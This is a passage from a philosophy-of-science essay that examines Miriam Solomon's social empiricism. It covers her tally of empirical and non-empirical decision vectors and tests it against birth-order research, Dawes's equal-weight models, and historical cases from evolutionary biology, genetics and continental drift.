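According to Jedlička, Solomon had proposed birth order as one of the influences for her models of scientific change before Sulloway's book came out. She reviewed the book at length in *Philosophy of Science* in 1998. The book offered the kind of model she had been asking for, with many variables whose effects could be measured. If birth order doubled the chance of backing a radical theory, it would be a strong non-empirical vector and unusually easy to observe.

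Later research has gone against the idea that birth order affects openness to radical theories. In 2015 Julia Rohrer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle examined more than 20,000 people in the United States, Britain and Germany and found no effect of birth order on imagination, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability or extraversion, though firstborns scored slightly higher on intelligence tests. In the same year Rodica Damian and Brent Roberts reported an average correlation of 0.02 between birth order and personality among about 377,000 American high school students, so birth order accounted for well under a tenth of one percent of the differences between them. More recently, Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee studied over 700,000 adults and found that middle and last children described themselves as somewhat more honest and agreeable, but neither trait is the same as openness to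 radical theories.

These studies test Sulloway's explanation more directly than they test his historical result. They relied mainly on questionnaires given to modern people, whereas most of his scientists grew up in earlier centuries, often in larger families. Birth order may have mattered more then, or it may affect what people do in a controversy without affecting how they describe themselves. But if younger siblings are no more open to new ideas than older ones, it is hard to see why they would have favored new theories so strongly. The choice of the 28 revolutions and the judgments about who counted as a supporter may have produced some of the difference. Someone listing the influences on a present-day field has no good reason to include birth order.

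The other vectors are supported by separate evidence, so the failure of one does not discredit them. But it shows that much can go wrong even when an influence is as simple to record as birth order. For pride or deference to authority, the historian must first decide how to measure the influence.

### Can anyone see the vectors, or tell the classes apart?

In reviews of Solomon's book, Robert Klee (2003) and Warren Schmaus (2005) both objected that she does not make clear how we are to discover which vectors were at work. Rolin and Wray add that non-empirical vectors are harder to detect than empirical ones. Scientists usually report at least some of the evidence that persuaded them, but they seldom report other influences, and scientists with ties to an industry or a religious group may conceal such influences to seem disinterested. This is a particular problem for policy makers, who would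 have to identify the vectors to adjust them.

A list compiled from published papers will therefore be skewed, making a community look more responsive to evidence than it is. Among non-empirical influences, it will include simplicity and consistency, which scientists openly argue for, but mostly miss pride and peer pressure. Solomon acknowledges that vectors are difficult to identify, and according to Rolin and Wray, she ranks this among the hardest challenges social empiricism faces. Interviews and private letters can correct some of the skew, but they will help less with influences that people have not noticed in themselves, such as the pull of whatever data they happened to see first.

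Even a complete list of decision vectors might not divide neatly into empirical and non-empirical ones. Rolin and Wray refer to Helen Longino's argument that data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions, and that those assumptions can carry social values. One of her examples is the assumption that human behavior comes in two kinds, masculine and feminine. Researchers who start from it look for differences between men and women and pay less attention to variation within each sex, so the differences between the sexes become the salient data. An observer could accurately record this as either salience, which is an empirical vector, or ideology, which is a non-empirical one.

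The motives of the geologists who resisted drift because of their own results are similarly hard to classify. Attachment to one's own data is an empirical vector and pride is a non-empirical one, but a geologist who has spent years collecting measurements that seem to contradict a theory may have both and may be unable to separate them. Jedlička makes a related point about a different grouping of the vectors, into psychological, social and cognitive ones. Pressure from colleagues begins as a social influence, but someone who absorbs it may come to see the evidence differently.

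A more radical objection is that evidence can support values. Clough (2020), in *Using Values as Evidence When There's Evidence For Values*, holds that political values are beliefs, which experience can support well or badly. On this view, a scientist with a well-supported feminist belief may make her research more objective by relying on it. Some of what Solomon classes as ideology could then count as empirical. Solomon had questioned this view of values in 2012. She could also answer that her definition concerns the success of the theory under dispute, so evidence for a political belief counts only if it bears on that theory. That would save the definition, but in a field such as the study of sex differences, the same evidence will often bear on both the political belief and the theory.

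In a 2008 symposium on Solomon's book, Clough and Richardson both questioned her division of decision vectors into classes and her plan to weigh many of them at once. Solomon published a five-page reply to the symposium's four papers in the same issue of *Perspectives on Science*. Whether Ewing's resistance is listed as pride or as attachment to his data makes little difference if one only wants to explain why geologists disagreed, but it matters a great deal if one adds up the vectors, because an influence listed under two names will be counted twice.

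## Judging the spread: Solomon's tally of influences

A list of influences helps us judge a field only if we know how the influences ought to be distributed. In her 2001 book, Solomon proposes a standard that a community meets when each theory has empirical decision vectors in proportion to its empirical successes, every theory with some success has the same number of non-empirical vectors, and nobody works on a theory with no success.

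Suppose that one theory has three empirical successes and its rival has one, and that eight empirical and ten non-empirical vectors are at work in the field. Six of the empirical vectors should favor the stronger theory and two the weaker, while the non-empirical vectors should divide equally. The weaker theory then has 7 of the 18 influences, or 39 percent, although it has only a quarter of the successes. With twice as many non-empirical vectors, it would have 12 of 28, or 43 percent. The standard therefore gives weaker theories a larger share in fields where many things other than evidence sway people. These are shares of influences rather than of people, since one influence may sway a single geologist and another hundreds.

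### Why successes and biases have different rules

The standard follows from Solomon's definition of rationality. According to Rolin and Wray, she calls any scientific practice rational if it leads to empirical success or truth, whether or not it is logical, clear or objective. She treats empirical successes as the primary goal of science because, unlike elegance and authority, they are "contingent on the world outside the inquirers". A theory's empirical successes are therefore a good reason for a community to put more effort into it.

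Pride and ideology give the community no such reason, but Solomon does not want scientists to wait until they have got rid of them. When the evidence is inconclusive, scientists who reason clearly can establish at most that more than one theory deserves work, not how many people should work on each. Something else has to divide scientists among the theories. Non-empirical influences can do this, and if they are equal on every side, they give no theory an unearned advantage, so any remaining difference between the theories will come from their successes.

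The weaker theory deserves some effort because it has usually succeeded where the stronger one has not, and a field that drops it may forget what it explained. A community should therefore stay divided as long as the rivals have different successes and no theory has them all. Solomon approves of general agreement only when one theory has every empirical success available in its domain.

In *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008), the historian Naomi Oreskes objects that arguably no theory has ever met this condition, not even plate tectonics, Solomon's own model case. This objection might not trouble Solomon much. *A more social epistemology*, the introduction to the symposium that included Oreskes's paper, attributes to Solomon the view that appropriate agreement is a rare limiting case and not something good in itself.

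Oreskes also complains that Solomon values dissent without considering its use as a political tool, for example against the evidence that tobacco causes cancer. Solomon's standard partly addresses this, because money from a tobacco company is itself a non-empirical vector and would appear in the tally as an excess on one side. But a rival theory needs only one success to qualify for an equal share of non-empirical support, and a company that pays for enough research can often find one.

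The rule against theories with no success is less harsh on new ideas than it looks, because explaining facts that were already known counts as a success, and a good new theory can do that on the day it appears. The rule matters more for theories that survive on political support. In *The Implications of Solomon's Social Empiricism about Pseudoscience*, Zargar (2025) uses Solomon's model to ask how pseudoscience differs from fruitful dissent. Zargar's example is Lysenkoism, the doctrine of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected Mendelian genetics with Stalin's backing.

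Solomon's standard is based on what theories have already achieved, while Kitcher's calculations are based on the chance that more work will succeed. An old theory with many successes may have little left to discover, in which case it would get more researchers under Solomon's rule than under Kitcher's. Anyone funding a field needs to consider a theory's prospects as well as its record.

### What the standard asks of individuals

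Solomon asks individual scientists only to work on theories that have some empirical success. They need not weigh the rivals impartially, and they may choose among such theories for any reason, including a bad one.

Rolin and Wray call Solomon's argument that individual scientists need no constraints a non sequitur. She shows that non-empirical vectors can spread people usefully over theories, but she admits that they sometimes lead a whole community astray. Her conclusion would follow only if the vectors always worked well. Rolin and Wray would ask more of scientists, borrowing the philosopher Michael Williams's idea that we may believe something without first proving it, provided that we defend or revise the belief when someone properly challenges it. A scientist who prefers a theory with one kind of success to a rival with another kind would have to explain why, if asked. A research group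 could divide this duty among its members.

Solomon could accept this extra demand without giving up much. Priestley answered his critics for years and still defended phlogiston, so a duty to answer need not destroy the diversity she values. A stricter duty to give up every preference that one can't justify by the evidence would threaten that diversity more, because it could lead everyone in a divided field to switch theories at once, like Kitcher's chemists.

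### Adding up influences without weighing them

To apply the standard, Solomon adds up the influences on each theory, counting each one in favor as plus one and each one against as minus one. She totals the empirical and non-empirical influences separately. A mild preference for simplicity thus counts as much as a large grant. This looks naive, since nobody believes that all influences are equally strong.

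Psychologists call such a sum an improper linear model. They contrast it with a proper one, which the philosophers Bishop and Trout write as

P = w1c1 + w2c2 + w3c3 + w4c4

Here P is the prediction, each c is the value of a cue, such as an applicant's test score, and each w is that cue's weight. In a proper model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past cases. In an improper model, the weights are set in some other way, and in the simplest version they are all equal apart from a plus or minus sign.

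Solomon supports this method by citing the American psychologist Robyn Dawes. She had already cited his 1988 book on rational choice in *Multivariate Models of Scientific Change*. In 1979 Dawes gathered studies in which people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information, and compared their accuracy with that of simple sums. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of the studies, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

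| What the judges had to predict | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at the University of Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges in all three studies, though only narrowly in the first. The judges in the first study were clinical psychologists reading the results of a personality test, and those in the third were the university's admissions committee. Equal weights also beat fitted weights in two of the studies, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance features of that sample.

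A simple calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose two unrelated cues vary equally, but one deserves three times the weight of the other. A score that weights them equally will still correlate at 0.89 with one that weights them correctly. If the cues themselves have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.96. Getting a sign wrong matters much more. With unrelated cues, subtracting the less important one instead of adding it lowers the correlation to 0.45. Dawes therefore thought that experts were still needed to choose the cues and to know in which direction each one points.

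Solomon's use of the method differs from these studies in two ways. First, Dawes could compare each prediction with a grade or a diagnosis, but there is no independent measure of how strongly a community leaned towards a theory for non-empirical reasons. Second, a tally can rank applicants correctly even if the size of each total means nothing, whereas Solomon's standard requires non-empirical totals to be equal, so the sizes matter. Dawes's evidence makes equal weights a reasonable choice when we don't know the real ones, but it does not show that two totals of 7 represent equal pressures.

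### Evolutionary biology after Darwin

Solomon's example of a good distribution is evolutionary biology after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most biologists soon accepted that species had evolved, but many doubted for decades that natural selection was the main cause. In Darwin's theory, small inherited differences affect which individuals survive and breed, and these differences add up over many generations. The theory had early successes. In 1862, for example, the naturalist Henry Walter Bates used it to explain why some harmless Amazonian butterflies look like bad-tasting ones that birds avoid.

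Natural selection also had serious difficulties. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the earth was too young for such a slow process. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out in 1867 that if offspring blend their parents' traits, a rare useful variation will be diluted within a few generations.

Three other theories competed with natural selection. Neo-Lamarckians thought animals pass on changes they acquire during life, which would explain why cave animals that never use their eyes have lost them. Saltationists thought new species appear in sudden jumps, which fitted the gaps in the fossil record. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries also grew evening primroses that seemed to produce new species in a single generation. Supporters of orthogenesis believed forces inside organisms drive their evolution in a fixed direction, even a harmful one, and cited the enormous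 antlers of the extinct Irish elk.

Biologists had many reasons besides the evidence for preferring one of these theories. Naturalists who had traveled, like Bates, had seen how species vary from place to place. Paleontologists worked with series of fossils that seemed to run in straight lines, and many leaned towards neo-Lamarckism or orthogenesis. Some people disliked a process that depended so heavily on chance and death, and preferred a theory in which an animal's own efforts counted. French biologists could take patriotic pride in Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

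Solomon's book lists the influences on the four theories by letter, with plus and minus signs. The net totals appear to be as follows.

| Theory | Empirical vectors | Non-empirical vectors | Non-empirical, without birth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Neo-Lamarckism | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Saltationism | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Orthogenesis | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The non-empirical totals are within two points of one another, which Solomon considers close enough for a good distribution. Two entries on her list concern birth order, whose influence later research has put in doubt. Removing them lowers every non-empirical total by one and leaves the gaps unchanged, so her verdict does not depend on them.

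The empirical totals are harder to assess. They should be proportional to each theory's successes, but they count the influences that worked through those successes, not the successes themselves. To check the proportion, we would need a separate list of what each theory had explained or predicted, and some way of weighting the items. Explaining the resemblance between two butterflies should not count as much as explaining the distribution of animals across the continents.

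Later events give Solomon's verdict some support. De Vries was one of the botanists who rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, and William Bateson, who also believed in evolution by jumps, became their leading advocate in Britain. Mendel's units of heredity do not blend, which removed Jenkin's difficulty, and by the 1930s mathematical biologists had shown that selection could act on small Mendelian differences. So natural selection came to be accepted partly through the work of people who had thought it unimportant. But the dispute might have ended the same way without them, since the German botanist Carl Correns also rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900 and was not campaigning for evolution by jumps.

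### Early genetics

Solomon's example of a less good distribution is genetics before the discovery of the structure of DNA. Embryologists objected that Mendelism could not explain how cells come to differ, a problem some historians call Lillie's paradox, after the embryologist Frank Lillie. According to Solomon, Mendelians ignored the problem or played it down, while others made it the basis of rival research programs. One of these rivals, Boris Ephrussi, did the French work on the cytoplasm that later helped to resolve the paradox.

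Solomon suspects that the imbalance in favor of Mendelism also prevented some research altogether. She names the American geneticist Ruth Sager, along with McClintock and Sonneborn, among those whose work geneticists neglected. In the 1950s Sager found that a green alga could inherit antibiotic resistance from only one of its parents, contrary to Mendel's laws. The genes responsible turned out to be outside the nucleus, but geneticists took many years to absorb such findings.

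The neglect of Sonneborn's work was worse, in Solomon's view. Sonneborn studied *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal with rows of tiny hairs on its surface. In 1965 he and Janine Beisson reported that when some rows were turned back to front, the animal's descendants inherited the reversed rows for hundreds of generations, although their genes were unchanged. The existing structure of the cell surface served as a pattern for the new one. This kind of inheritance does not depend on DNA in either the nucleus or the cytoplasm, so it was even harder to fit into the accepted picture than Sager's findings.

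By the 1950s most geneticists accepted the view that DNA is a master molecule directing the cell. Solomon argues that the old imbalance of influences still affected this agreement. She thinks it is wrong to equate a gene with a portion of a chromosome, or later with a length of DNA, though this looked like a simple discovery of what genes are made of. In her view, many genetic phenomena make no sense if DNA directs the cell without being affected by it. Agreement on the master molecule fails her condition for consensus because the dissenters had successes that the accepted theory could not match.

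Some historians doubt that geneticists neglected McClintock as much as the familiar story suggests. She became president of the Genetics Society of America in 1945, and Nathaniel Comfort's 2001 biography argues that her colleagues accepted her evidence that genetic elements can move, but not her theory that these elements control development. If Comfort is right, some of the resistance was ordinary scientific caution and doesn't belong in a tally of biases.

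Solomon's short account of genetics also shows how much can depend on weights. Her 2001 article lists four sources of support for Mendelism in the United States: institutions, industry, the eugenics community, and the appeal of the idea that the nucleus rules the cell. It lists three influences on the other side: the embryologists' reservations, the conservatism of European universities, and the wish to compete with the Americans. Weighted equally, these give a tally of 4 to 3, which is no more uneven than the totals for evolution. The tally becomes 4 to 2 if the embryologists' reservations are counted as empirical, since they concerned something Mendelism could not explain. Her book treats the case at greater length, but the article's verdict that the influences were badly skewed seems to rest on how powerful the American ones were and on what happened to the losers' work, neither of which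 an equal-weight tally includes.

### How far the result depends on the counting

The verdict on evolutionary biology also depends on how one divides the field. Solomon counts four theories, but many people at the time saw two sides, for and against Darwin's explanation of evolution. If we add up the scores of the three rivals, the non-empirical influences come to 5 for natural selection and 19 against it, which turns an example of good distribution into one of very bad distribution. This sum may exaggerate the imbalance, because it counts an influence that favored all three rivals, such as a dislike of chance, three times. If the rivals shared nearly all their influences, a two-sided count would be much closer to 5 for and 7 against.

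Dividing theories more finely also causes a problem. Two theories with some success should each have half of the non-empirical influences. But if the supporters of one theory split into three schools, each with a success of its own, the three schools together should have three quarters, so a camp could increase its due share just by splitting.

Solomon could answer that two theories are distinct when they have different empirical successes, since those successes are her reason for wanting work on both. This favors the count of four, because blind cave animals, gaps in the fossil record and oversized antlers are different things to explain. But biologists sometimes combined the theories. The American paleontologist Alpheus Hyatt believed both that acquired characters are inherited and that lines of animals grow old and decline in a fixed way, so it is not obvious which column his influences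 belong in.

Double counting and doubtful labels matter a good deal here, because the empirical totals for evolution are so small that a single entry can change their order. Suppose a critic reclassifies one of natural selection's two empirical vectors as non-empirical, and one of neo-Lamarckism's non-empirical vectors as empirical. All four theories then have the same non-empirical score of 6. But neo-Lamarckism, which had looked weakest on the evidence, now has two empirical vectors, while natural selection, the eventual winner, has one.

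Correlated influences are a different problem, since each may be real and separately recorded. A French biologist of 1900 might have learned Lamarck's ideas from his teachers, admired Lamarck as a compatriot, and needed the approval of senior colleagues who thought the same. That makes three pluses for neo-Lamarckism. Suppose each influence alone would have won over 30 biologists in a field of 100. Together they win over 90 if they act on different people, but only 30 if they all act on the same French biologists. Correlated cues did little harm in Dawes's studies because he wanted to rank cases, but in Solomon's tally they can lead to one national tradition being counted as three influences.

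Solomon defends equal weights with Dawes's evidence, which is a fair reply to critics who would rather trust a historian's overall impression. An impression also weighs influences, but nobody else can inspect how. With a list, a critic can at least see which entry to dispute. Solomon also describes what philosophers can offer scientists as "only advice", which can't guarantee success and which a community may ignore without harm. She thinks the physicists who settled on the Copenhagen interpretation were lucky in this way, because rival theories usually have successes of their own that would be lost.

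These replies justify using the tally to look for large imbalances, but not to distinguish a 5 from a 7. Anyone who applies it to a present-day field can check a result by recounting with closely related theories merged, correlated influences combined and doubtful entries left out. If nearly every influence still favors one approach, the imbalance is probably real despite the objections about weights and labels. If the recounts disagree, the tally is inconclusive, and the neglected approach's actual results are a better guide to whether it needs more people.

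### Solomon's change of mind about the invisible hand

Solomon did not always think that anyone needed to do this counting. Some philosophers rely on an invisible hand of reason to turn scientists' private ambitions and biases into a good distribution of research, much as Adam Smith's invisible hand leads people who seek only their own gain to serve the public. In her 2001 book, Solomon includes her own 1992 paper among the works that rely on such a mechanism, and she rejects the idea.

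The 1992 paper, *Scientific Rationality and Human Reasoning*, examined plate tectonics, where biased geologists came to agree on a highly successful theory. One can judge mental shortcuts by their effect on a community without assuming an invisible hand, but a dispute that ended so well could easily suggest that biases tend to work out for the best.

Her doubts came soon afterwards. In August 1993 she gave a talk in Newcastle, Australia, titled "Is There An Invisible Hand of Reason?", and by 1995 she thought it unlikely that social factors generally produce scientific success in this way. The history of genetics probably had much to do with the change. The historical works she cited in 1992 are mostly about continental drift, but *Multivariate Models of Scientific Change* also cites *Beyond the Gene*, Jan Sapp's history of research on inheritance through the cytoplasm, which is one of Solomon's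 main sources for the resistance to Mendelism.

One bad case is enough to refute the claim that private motives always spread research well, and genetics provides one even if some details are in dispute. But one case doesn't show that good distributions are rare. Solomon studied only a handful of episodes and did not pick them at random, so we can't infer from them how often a field left to itself will do well. A more modest believer in the invisible hand could accept everything she reports about genetics and still hold that most fields resemble evolutionary biology. Kitcher's position is close to this.

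## Telling bias from credit: continental drift and studies of working scientists

Whether a field will divide its scientists well among competing approaches without central direction depends partly on what motivates them. A scientist who wants credit will consider how promising an approach is and how many others are working on it, while one swayed by loyalty to a teacher, or by the rocks he studied when young, may consider neither. Both motives can put the same number of scientists on each approach, but scientists who seek credit should respond differently from biased ones when conditions change.

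### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a chemist is choosing between two equally promising methods, one of which has more users. If she wants the prize, she will prefer the method with fewer users. If she gives in to peer pressure, she will prefer the one with more. If she uses the method she learned as a student, the number of users will not affect her choice.

How scientists respond to a change in a method's prospects, or in the reward for using it, should also show who is seeking the prize. In the first worked case of Kitcher's model, X-rays had at most a 0.6 chance of success and toy models at most 0.3, and 100 prize seekers settled with 68 on X-rays and 32 on toy models. If an improvement raised the ceiling for toy models to 0.4, the split would be 60 to 40. If a donor instead doubled the prize for success with toy models only, it would be 50 to 50. Chemists who stick with the method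 they were trained in would not move in either case.

If a funder doubles a prize that any method can win and the split between methods doesn't change, the funder can't conclude that the researchers don't care about credit. Kitcher's prize seekers compare their chance of winning with one method to their chance with the other, and multiplying both chances by the value of the prize doesn't change which is larger. The chemists would therefore split 68 to 32 whatever the prize was worth. A larger prize might bring more chemists to the problem, but with 200 of them the split would still be about two to one.

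| What changes | Prize seekers | People who follow the crowd | People who keep to their training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach becomes more crowded | Some leave it | More join it | No change |
| One approach becomes more promising | Some join it | They join after others have | No change until universities train new people |
| A prize appears for one approach only | Some join it | They join after others have | No change |
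| A prize open to every approach grows | Same split | Same split | Same split |

Scientists who seek prizes sometimes join the crowd too. They stay with everyone else if a new method needs a critical mass, and in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation they crowded onto the easier project because they couldn't see how many others were working on it. A project with better prospects also attracts scientists who only want the truth and would have moved without a prize. How scientists respond to crowding and changes in reward is therefore better evidence about the role of credit than how they respond to new data, because crowding and rewards change what a scientist can win without changing what she has reason to believe.

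The effect of training is the hardest to isolate, because training changes a person's chances of success with each method. A chemist who spent five years learning to read X-ray photographs is more likely to succeed with X-rays than by building toy models. She may stay with X-rays out of habit, or because she has worked out that she would be a poor builder. To find out which, we need to compare people who have the same skills but face different rewards.

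### Chemists sorted by training

Suppose the 100 chemists ignore the prize and use whichever method their university taught them. If 55 learned to take X-rays and 45 learned to build models, the community has a 0.894 chance of finding the structure. This is the best possible result to three decimal places, and higher than the 0.887 that prize seekers reach. If 97 learned to take X-rays and only three learned to build models, the chance falls to 0.678. If the universities favored the weaker method, so that three learned to take X-rays and 97 learned to build models, the chance is 0.455, which is lower than the 0.600 if everyone took X-rays.

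The universities may have decided what to teach because of the equipment they owned or the professors they happened to hire. Such decisions need not depend on how well either method works, so bias can do better than credit or fail badly. Competition for a prize gives some protection against failure, because crowding into one method lowers each person's chance of the prize and drives some people to the other. This protection is weak when one method is unlikely to succeed. With ceilings of 0.8 and 0.1, prize seekers also settled at a split of 97 to 3.

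A good result therefore does not show that credit produced it. In the first worked case, a split of 55 to 45 is better than 68 to 32, but it includes 13 more builders than the prize can explain. An observer who had estimated the two ceilings correctly would have to look for another reason that those 13 stayed.

### Taking sides over continental drift

Wegener supported continental drift with similarities between the rocks of South America and South Africa, fossils from the southern continents, and traces of ancient climates, but he could not identify a believable force that would move the continents. Although the evidence was inconclusive, geologists tended to take sides, according to Solomon. Supporters of drift included geologists who had done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere and people who wanted to explain mountains by the sideways movement of continents. Opponents worked in the tradition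 of the nineteenth-century geologist Charles Lyell, who explained the earth's features by slow, gradual change, and they played down the data that favored drift.

Southern fieldwork looks like an influence that predicts which theory geologists chose, whatever credit they stood to gain. O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, reports that as early as the 1870s, geologists working in Africa and India inferred from fossil plants and reptiles that Africa, India and Australia had once been connected. They can't have been seeking credit for supporting drift, because this was decades before Wegener. But they did not need drift to explain the connection, because geologists commonly assumed that the ocean basins were sunken continents. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes how the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess attributed the similarities to a giant continent that once covered the whole earth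 and then broke up. So southern fieldwork inclined people to believe in a lost connection, and only indirectly in drift.

By the 1920s a geologist with southern experience also had a practical reason to work on drift. He knew the rocks and could publish comparisons that his northern colleagues could not, so ambition and his memories would both have led him to drift. Holmes is a slightly better test because he had worked in the Southern Hemisphere but made his name in Britain through research on radioactivity. Southern rocks offered him fewer chances of credit than someone who studied them full time would have had. But drift would have made his own specialty important to a major theory, and an ambitious man might have chosen it for that reason alone.

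Deference is easier to tell from ambition. Solomon says that the prestige and mathematical sophistication of Harold Jeffreys, the leading British opponent, impressed many who rejected drift. Deference to him drew them to the majority side, where they had more competitors and would get no credit if drift proved right. But a geologist who couldn't check Jeffreys's calculations had good reason to trust them.

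Holmes's work suggests a way to check whether geologists rejected drift because of the mechanics or because they deferred to Jeffreys. Jeffreys had attacked the idea that continents push through the solid ocean floor. Holmes took up a theory that slow currents in the hot rock below the crust build mountains, and argued that such currents also carry the continents along. His 1944 textbook presented this different mechanism to students. Geologists who had objected to the mechanics should then have become more interested in drift, while those deferring to Jeffreys would have waited for him to change his mind, which he never did. Solomon's article doesn't count supporters before and after the textbook, so it can't settle the question. Some opponents were certainly unmoved, including Bailey Willis, who according to O'Hara called drift a fairytale in 1944.

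### Who changed sides first

The evidence that changed most geologists' minds came in the 1960s, first from the magnetism of volcanic rocks, then from magnetic patterns over the deep-sea ridges, and then from measurements of shifting plates. Solomon reports that specialists in ancient magnetism tended to accept drift first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, stratigraphers (who study layers of rock), and finally geologists who worked on the continents. Scientists were more easily convinced by data from their own work or subfield, and those who worked far from the first discoveries resisted longest.

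If ambition had driven the scientists, they would have accepted drift in nearly the same order. The specialists in magnetism had the instruments and skills to make the next discoveries, and there was plenty of credit for those who moved early. In Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human induced climate change*, Oreskes counts more than two dozen scientists who did the key work. The sequence therefore doesn't show whether vivid data or the prospect of recognition persuaded the first converts.

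The exceptions are more useful. Ewing, Heirtzler, Le Pichon and Worzel at first resisted the new theory because of their own results. All four worked at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, which had an enormous collection of ocean-floor data, so few people were better placed to win credit by adopting the theory. Their resistance fits pride or attachment to their own data better than ambition, though they may also have hoped to win credit by refuting drift. Heirtzler and Le Pichon later changed their minds, and both published major papers supporting the new theory in 1968.

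A race for priority also does not easily explain why the continental geologists, the last converts, accepted drift. By then, others had made the main discoveries. The geologists could still earn credit by applying the theory to the continents, but the accumulated evidence and peer pressure more likely changed their minds.

### Two readings of Alexander du Toit

Kitcher uses du Toit to show that a community can gain from a stubborn minority. He does not say that du Toit was after credit, and he regards du Toit's choice to defend drift as irrational if the geophysical arguments made drift implausible. On Solomon's account, we would expect that choice given du Toit's experience. He was a South African who spent most of his career studying southern rocks, and in 1923 he traveled to South America to compare its geology with South Africa's.

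Ambition would explain the same behavior. Du Toit had unusual knowledge and few competitors, so he could expect a large share of the credit if geologists accepted drift, although he died in 1948, well before they did. National loyalty may also have influenced him. To separate these motives, we would have to compare du Toit with other geologists who knew the same rocks but had less to gain from drift.

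Anyone in the 1930s who wanted more research on drift would have needed to know which explanation was right. If du Toit accepted drift because of the rocks he had seen, the best policy would have been to pay for northern geologists to visit South Africa. If he was hoping for recognition, a prize for research on drift might have attracted more geologists to compete with him.

### When is agreement proper?

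Geologists eventually had to decide whether anyone should keep working against drift. Solomon argues that by the mid-1960s, plate tectonics had successes throughout the field. Specialists still overrated the successes closest to their own work, but this no longer divided them because they all favored the same theory. In her view, the community chose plate tectonics because it succeeded throughout the field, although no individual geologist chose it for that reason. These successes were necessary for agreement but not sufficient, and it also took persuasive conferences and the bandwagon effect.

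Plate tectonics is thus the model for Solomon's 2001 rule that agreement is proper "only in the extreme case that one theory has all the empirical successes". Oreskes objects in *The devil is in the (historical) details* that even this case breaks the rule, because in the 1960s plate tectonics left puzzles about the structure and strength of the earth's interior and about some persistent features of the continents.

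Part of this objection depends on what counts as a success. If no theory could explain a certain feature of the continents, that feature was a problem for plate tectonics but not a success for any rival theory, and plate tectonics might still have had every success available at the time. Oreskes would need to show that a rival explained something plate tectonics could not. This seems more plausible for the strength of the earth's interior, since belief in a strong, rigid earth was one of the main reasons for thinking the continents were fixed.

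Solomon could also have kept her looser rule from 1994, under which agreement is proper if the chosen theory has greater empirical success than its rivals and people agreed on it because of that success. Plate tectonics would easily meet this standard. But so would a theory that was only slightly more successful than its rival, and the whole community could then abandon the rival, as Kitcher's chemists did at 0.51 to 0.49. The strict rule prevents this, but under it agreement is almost never proper.

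Solomon replied to Oreskes in 2008 that the goal of science is success, not agreement. On this view, it doesn't matter much if few theories meet the standard, because the standard is mainly useful for deciding when a community should keep some people working on the alternatives. Oreskes has a less demanding view of agreement. In Physics Today, she described it as emerging as knowledge matures and stabilizes, which can happen while some puzzles remain.

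Solomon's case for funding dissenters assumes that they are usually underprivileged, which Oreskes also denies. Solomon answered that she favors only productive dissent, which develops successes that other theories lack. This criterion depends on what a theory has already done, so applying it requires less foresight than it seems to. Drift, for example, would have qualified in the 1920s, because it already explained fossils and rocks that theories of fixed continents could explain only by positing sunken land. People will still argue, though, about whether a given result is a success.

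Oreskes also complains that Solomon exaggerates her originality by overlooking historians who had already found a middle way between pure reason and pure social influence. These historians include Martin Rudwick, who wrote about a nineteenth-century dispute over the age of certain rocks, and Peter Galison, who wrote about instruments in particle physics. Solomon replies that she was proposing a way to judge science, not writing its history. That is a fair answer on originality, but it doesn't defend her judgment of plate tectonics, which depends on getting the history right.

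### Risky and cautious topics in biomedical chemistry

Historical cases involve few people, and historians already know how the cases ended. Publication records cover far more decisions but rarely show why scientists made them.

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; journal version 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used almost 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical articles to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals if the same article mentioned both. A cautious article repeats existing links. A riskier one links two known chemicals for the first time, and a still riskier one introduces a new chemical, a move they call a jump. They also recorded whether each link between known chemicals lay within a cluster of related chemicals or bridged two clusters.

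From 1983 to 2008, 85.8 percent of the links were repeats, 12.4 percent were new links between known chemicals and 1.8 percent were jumps. These shares hardly changed from year to year, even though possible new links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. The steady shares are consistent with habit, since scientists looking for uncrowded territory might have moved towards the unexplored links as these multiplied. The evidence is not strong, though, because most possible links are worthless and their number is a poor guide to the chance of credit.

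Risky articles received more citations on average, and their citations also varied more. Within three years, articles that only repeated known links received an average of 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist deciding whether to take the risk would also have to allow for projects that fail and produce no article. If she cares only about her average number of citations, a project on a new link is worth choosing when it succeeds at least 76 percent as often as a cautious one. For a project on a new chemical, the figure is 65 percent.

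Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often. They conclude that cautious projects bring more citations on average, and that scientists who take risks must want something more than citations, probably a chance at extraordinary recognition. As evidence, they examined 241,176 articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes, published in the 30 years before each award. The winners had introduced new chemicals and made new links within clusters more often than scientists in general.

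The conclusion depends on a failure rate that nobody observed, because failed projects leave no articles. The publication record is compatible with projects on new links succeeding half as often as cautious ones, or 90 percent as often. At half, a scientist would get 5.5 citations from risky projects for every 8.38 from cautious ones, and those who choose risk would be gambling for something bigger. At 90 percent, she would get 9.9 from risky projects. Most scientists would then be too cautious even for their own good, which would suggest habit or fear of failure instead of ambition.

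Evidence from prize winners is not enough to answer the question, because it leaves out scientists who took risks and failed. Novel results can also come from research that wasn't risky. O'Connor uses Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin as an example of conservative research that happened to be enormously successful. In a network of chemicals, such a discovery would look like a risky jump.

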